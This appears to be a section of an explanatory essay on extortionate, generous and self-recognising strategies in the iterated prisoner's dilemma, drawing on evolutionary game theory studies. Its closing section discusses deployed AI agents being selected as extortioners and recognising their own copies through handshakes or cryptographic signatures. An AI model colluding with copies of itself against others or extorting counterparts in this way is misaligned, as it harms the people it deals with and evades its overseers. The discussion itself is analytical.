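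The two kinds of dominance can favor different strategies. In a donation game with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, when an extortioner with a factor of 100 plays Pavlov, the extortioner scores 1.13 and Pavlov scores 0.01. But Pavlov scores 2 against another Pavlov, more than the extortioner's 1.13, and its 0.01 against the extortioner is more than the 0 that a second extortioner would get. Pavlov therefore dominates extortion in the textbook sense, although it loses every match against an extortioner.

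### Winning matches and scoring points

Stewart and Plotkin entered an extortioner with a factor of 2 in a tournament of about 20 strategies, reported in *Extortion and cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012). According to Shulman, the extortioner won more matches than any other strategy except constant defection, but had the second-lowest score, ahead of only constant defection. A generous strategy with the same factor scored the most. Shulman suspects that many of the defector's wins meant little. Against tit-for-tat, for instance, its whole lead comes from the first round.

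A tournament's result also depends on whether strategies play against their own copies. The table gives average scores for five strategies in endless games with the standard payoffs. Tit-for-tat opens by cooperating.

| Strategy | Matches won | Average against the other four | Average including its own copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 2 | 2.31 | 2.05 |
| Extortion by a factor of 3 | 2 | 2.06 | 1.85 |
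| Generous with a factor of 3 | 0 | 2.05 | 2.24 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0 | 2.00 | 2.20 |
| Always cooperate | 0 | 1.98 | 2.18 |

One extra match per strategy moves the extortioner from second place to last and the generous strategy from third to first.

Extortionate strategies don't rank near the top of larger tournaments either, even when no strategy plays a copy of itself. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) drew random groups from 195 strategies and ran about 45,600 tournaments, some with errors and some with an uncertain number of rounds. No extortionate or generous zero-determinant strategy was among the 15 best in any format. Machine learning produced ten of the 15 best strategies in the standard format.

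Glynatsi and colleagues suggest that zero-determinant strategies try to exploit everyone and can't return to cooperation with strong opponents. That may explain why extortioners did poorly, but generous strategies exploit nobody. Strategies whose play measured closer to extortion tended to rank higher in the tournaments, which seems to favour extortion. But the measure is the distance described earlier, which is also small for tit-for-tat, so the finding may only mean that retaliating helps.

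### Playing against one's own kind

In *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, Adami and Hintze (2013) studied what happens when successful strategies multiply. Their main example is the equalizer (0.99, 0.97, 0.02, 0.01), which holds every opponent's score at 2.

| | Against the equalizer | Against Pavlov |
|---|---|---|
| Equalizer's score | 2 | 2.45 |
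| Pavlov's score | 2 | 3 |

The equalizer beats Pavlov by 2.45 to 2. But it also holds its own copies to 2, while two Pavlovs get 3 each. Pavlov therefore has the higher average in any large population that contains both.

Adami and Hintze tested this in a simulated population of 1,024 agents. Each agent played eight others chosen at random, and higher-scoring agents left more copies. The Pavlov strategy displaced the equalizer whether equalizers started as 40 or 60 per cent of the population.

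With these payoffs, however, Pavlov is itself vulnerable to defectors. A constant defector averages 3 against Pavlov, the same as Pavlov averages against itself, while Pavlov averages only 0.5 against the defector. Defectors can therefore drift into a population of Pavlovs and then take over. The equalizer can also win against some cooperative strategies. Adami and Hintze give the example of a strategy that often forgives, which scores 2.11 against itself while the equalizer scores 2.125 against it.

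Mutation removes even this advantage. When Adami and Hintze started with a population of equalizers and let the probabilities mutate, the population evolved into that same forgiving strategy. An equalizer's four probabilities must satisfy an exact relationship, so most of its mutants are no longer equalizers.

Extortioners do even worse among themselves. In a population of factor-3 extortioners, everyone scores 1, but a newcomer that always cooperates scores 1.91. Cooperators spread until extortioners make up four ninths of the population, where both types average 2.52. A constant defector would average 3.22 in that mixture, so the mixture doesn't last either.

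### Extortion as a stepping stone

Extortion can still help cooperation start. Hilbe and colleagues consider a population of constant defectors in the donation game above. The table gives the score of the strategy in each row, with an extortion factor of 2.

| | Against Pavlov | Against always defect | Against extortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pavlov | 2 | −0.5 | 0.42 |
| Always defect | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
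| Extortion | 0.84 | 0 | 0 |

A few Pavlovs among defectors die out, because Pavlov scores lower than defectors until it makes up half of the population. Extortioners score the same as defectors when there is nobody to exploit, so their number can grow by chance. Once they exceed about 54 per cent of the population, a single Pavlov scores higher than its neighbours, because extortioners sometimes cooperate in return when it cooperates. Pavlov then takes over and the extortioners die out.

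Hilbe and colleagues call extortion a catalyst for this reason. In their simulations tit-for-tat was a slightly better catalyst, so the effect doesn't depend on demanding an unequal share. Both strategies help because they defect against defectors but respond to cooperation.

Extortion acts as a catalyst only if the population is large enough for Pavlov to displace the extortioners, which in this game takes more than 1 + χ players. In smaller populations extortion can persist, because players do not play against themselves. For example, in a group of two Pavlovs and three extortioners with a factor of 100, each Pavlov has one other Pavlov to cooperate with and averages 0.51, while each extortioner has two Pavlovs to exploit and averages 0.57. In a very large population with the same proportions, Pavlov would average 0.81 and the extortioner 0.45.

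Hilbe and colleagues also let populations explore all memory-one strategies. Selection favoured extortion only in populations of up to about 10 players in the donation game, and up to about 20 with the standard payoffs.

### Why moderate generosity lasts

In larger populations, generous strategies have the advantage. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, call a strategy robust if, in a population of N, no newcomer has more than a 1 in N chance of replacing it, which is the chance a newcomer with no advantage would have. They assume weak selection, meaning differences in payoff only slightly affect who copies whom.

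Suppose everyone plays a generous strategy with factor χ, and a newcomer scores L points less than the mutual-cooperation payoff against them. A resident then loses χL when it meets the newcomer. Over the whole course of a possible takeover, from one newcomer to N, the newcomers' loss counts with a weight of 2N − 1 and the residents' loss with a weight of N + 1. Newcomers can at best cooperate fully among themselves, as the residents already do, so they have no advantage as long as

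χ ≤ (2N − 1)/(N + 1)

| Population | Largest robust factor |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 1.73 |
| 100 | 1.97 |
| Very large | 2 |

A generous strategy can therefore still spread if its player loses up to about twice as much as a defector loses by defecting. The generous strategy from earlier sections, with a factor of 3, is too generous to spread in a population of any size.

Stewart and Plotkin also prove that in populations of more than two players, a robust generous strategy can displace any zero-determinant strategy whose baseline is below the mutual-cooperation payoff, including every extortionate strategy. When they simulated evolution among all memory-one strategies, larger populations spent over 100 times as long near the robust generous strategies as expected by chance.

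Generous strategies are robust, but they can still be displaced. Unconditional cooperators do as well as generous players in a generous population, so they can accumulate by chance, and defectors then exploit them. Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen describe a cycle in which cooperation breaks down through excessive altruism and recovers through extortion. When they removed extortioners from their simulations, the average payoff fell at every population size they tried.

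Generous strategies can be robust without being the best available. *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2018) paired 164 strategies in populations of 2 to 14 and measured how often a single newcomer took over. An extortioner with a factor of 4 ranked 16th in populations of two, 81st in populations of three and 145th in populations of 14. A generous strategy with a factor of 2 rose from 112th to 70th over the same range. Both changes match the theory's predictions, but more complex programs beat both strategies. The ranks also contradict Glynatsi and colleagues, who describe zero-determinant strategies as effective invaders.

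### Partners and rivals

Game theorists use the terms partner and rival for the two aims behind these results. A rival never scores less than its opponent. A partner cooperates with other partners, and an opponent can never score more than the mutual-cooperation payoff against it, or score that much unless the partner does too.

Extortioners and constant defectors are rivals. Generous strategies with a factor above 1 are partners, so they can lose to their opponent. An equalizer with a target of 2 is neither, because it loses to a constant defector and doesn't sustain cooperation with copies of itself. Tit-for-tat is both in an endless game without errors, provided it opens by cooperating. With errors, it is no longer a partner, because a single mistaken defection ends the steady cooperation between two tit-for-tat players.

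In a population of two, a strategy can only outscore the other by beating the other player directly, which favours rivals. As the population grows, a player's score depends more on its games against players using the same strategy, and partners earn the most in those games.

### Strategies that recognise their copies

Adami and Hintze gave their equalizer a tag that let its copies recognise each other. The copies cooperated among themselves and used the equalizer strategy against everyone else. These tagged equalizers could displace constant defectors once they made up more than 20 per cent of the population. If the defectors also recognised and cooperated with their own kind, the threshold rose to 69 per cent.

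The same calculation for a factor-3 extortioner that cooperates with its copies gives these thresholds in a large population:

| Other strategy in the population | Share above which the extortioner spreads |
|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0 |
| Always defect | 0 |
| Generous with a factor of 2 | 33% |
| Tit-for-tat | 50% |

Extortioners that recognize each other by a tag avoid the weakness that keeps ordinary extortioners from spreading. Adami and Hintze expect this advantage to be short-lived, because other strategies can evolve to imitate the tag.

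Copies can also recognise each other by how they play. Lee, Harper and Fryer (2015), in *The Art of War*, wrote a program that spends its first ten rounds choosing the moves that reveal most about its opponent. Its copies choose moves by the same rule, so each can check whether the other's moves follow it. Without errors, the program usually detects a different strategy within three moves. When 5 per cent of moves are errors, it can identify 98 per cent of generous players, which are the hardest to distinguish from copies, while still recognising 90 per cent of its copies.

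In populations of 100, a single copy of this program took over from extortioners 51 times as often as a newcomer with no advantage would, and from a robust generous strategy 16 times as often. Stewart and Plotkin's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the simulations included errors and did not keep selection weak. The program also bases its play on an estimate of how many copies of itself there are, cooperating with outsiders while it is rare and often defecting once it is common.

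Knight and colleagues found that such recognition can arise without anyone designing it. They trained three small programs to take over populations made up half of the program's copies and half of another strategy. Two of them developed a handshake, a fixed series of opening moves that copies use to identify each other. One cooperates twice, defects once, and then keeps cooperating only if its opponent opened the same way. In a population of 14, 13 copies held off a single newcomer 99.7 per cent of the time, compared with 92.9 per cent for a strategy with no advantage. Programs trained to maximise their payoff had no handshake and were better at entering other populations but worse at defending their own.

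### Selecting and copying AI systems

Developers also copy what scores well when they choose between versions of an agent, but they decide what counts as scoring well. If they reward an agent for outscoring its opponents, the tournaments suggest that they will select defectors and extortioners. A developer who rewards total points but tests only against other companies' agents can also select them, as the five-strategy table shows. The selected agent may then do badly once it is deployed widely enough to meet copies of itself.

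Some agents never meet their copies. Purchasing agents, for example, deal with sales agents, so they can all be extortioners without facing each other. Hilbe and colleagues simulated this situation with 40 hosts, each interacting with its own 20 symbionts. When both populations evolved at the same rate, both ended up defecting. When the symbionts evolved 200 times as fast, the hosts became extortioners and gained more than ten times as much as the symbionts.

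The faster side loses because it adapts to the hosts' current strategy before that strategy changes. If sellers retrain their agents every week and a buyer updates its own once a year, the buyer is in the hosts' position. This comparison holds only if the sellers' training finds the reply with the highest long-run payoff, and no-regret learners do not find it.

The obstacles that stop a rare strategy from spreading in nature matter much less for software. A mutant starts as a single individual and has to survive among players using other strategies. A developer can replace every deployed copy with one update, and if its agents make up enough of the market, the new strategy passes a threshold of 33 or 50 per cent at once. The copies are also exact, so random mutation does not erode an equalizer, although retraining could still change its probabilities. But a developer can also withdraw a strategy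 that scores well if customers or regulators object.

Recognition is also easier for software. Agents from one company could identify each other with cryptographic signatures, which are much harder to fake than an animal's markings or a known series of opening moves. Language models may not favour each other just because they are copies, since Za and colleagues found that identity itself does not make them cooperate more. But the programs in Knight and colleagues' experiment learned their handshakes when trained for takeover, and a developer that trained its agents to gain market share would be using a similar objective. Those programs had at most 16 internal states and played only the prisoner's dilemma, so they are weak evidence of how likely a large model is to learn the same behaviour.
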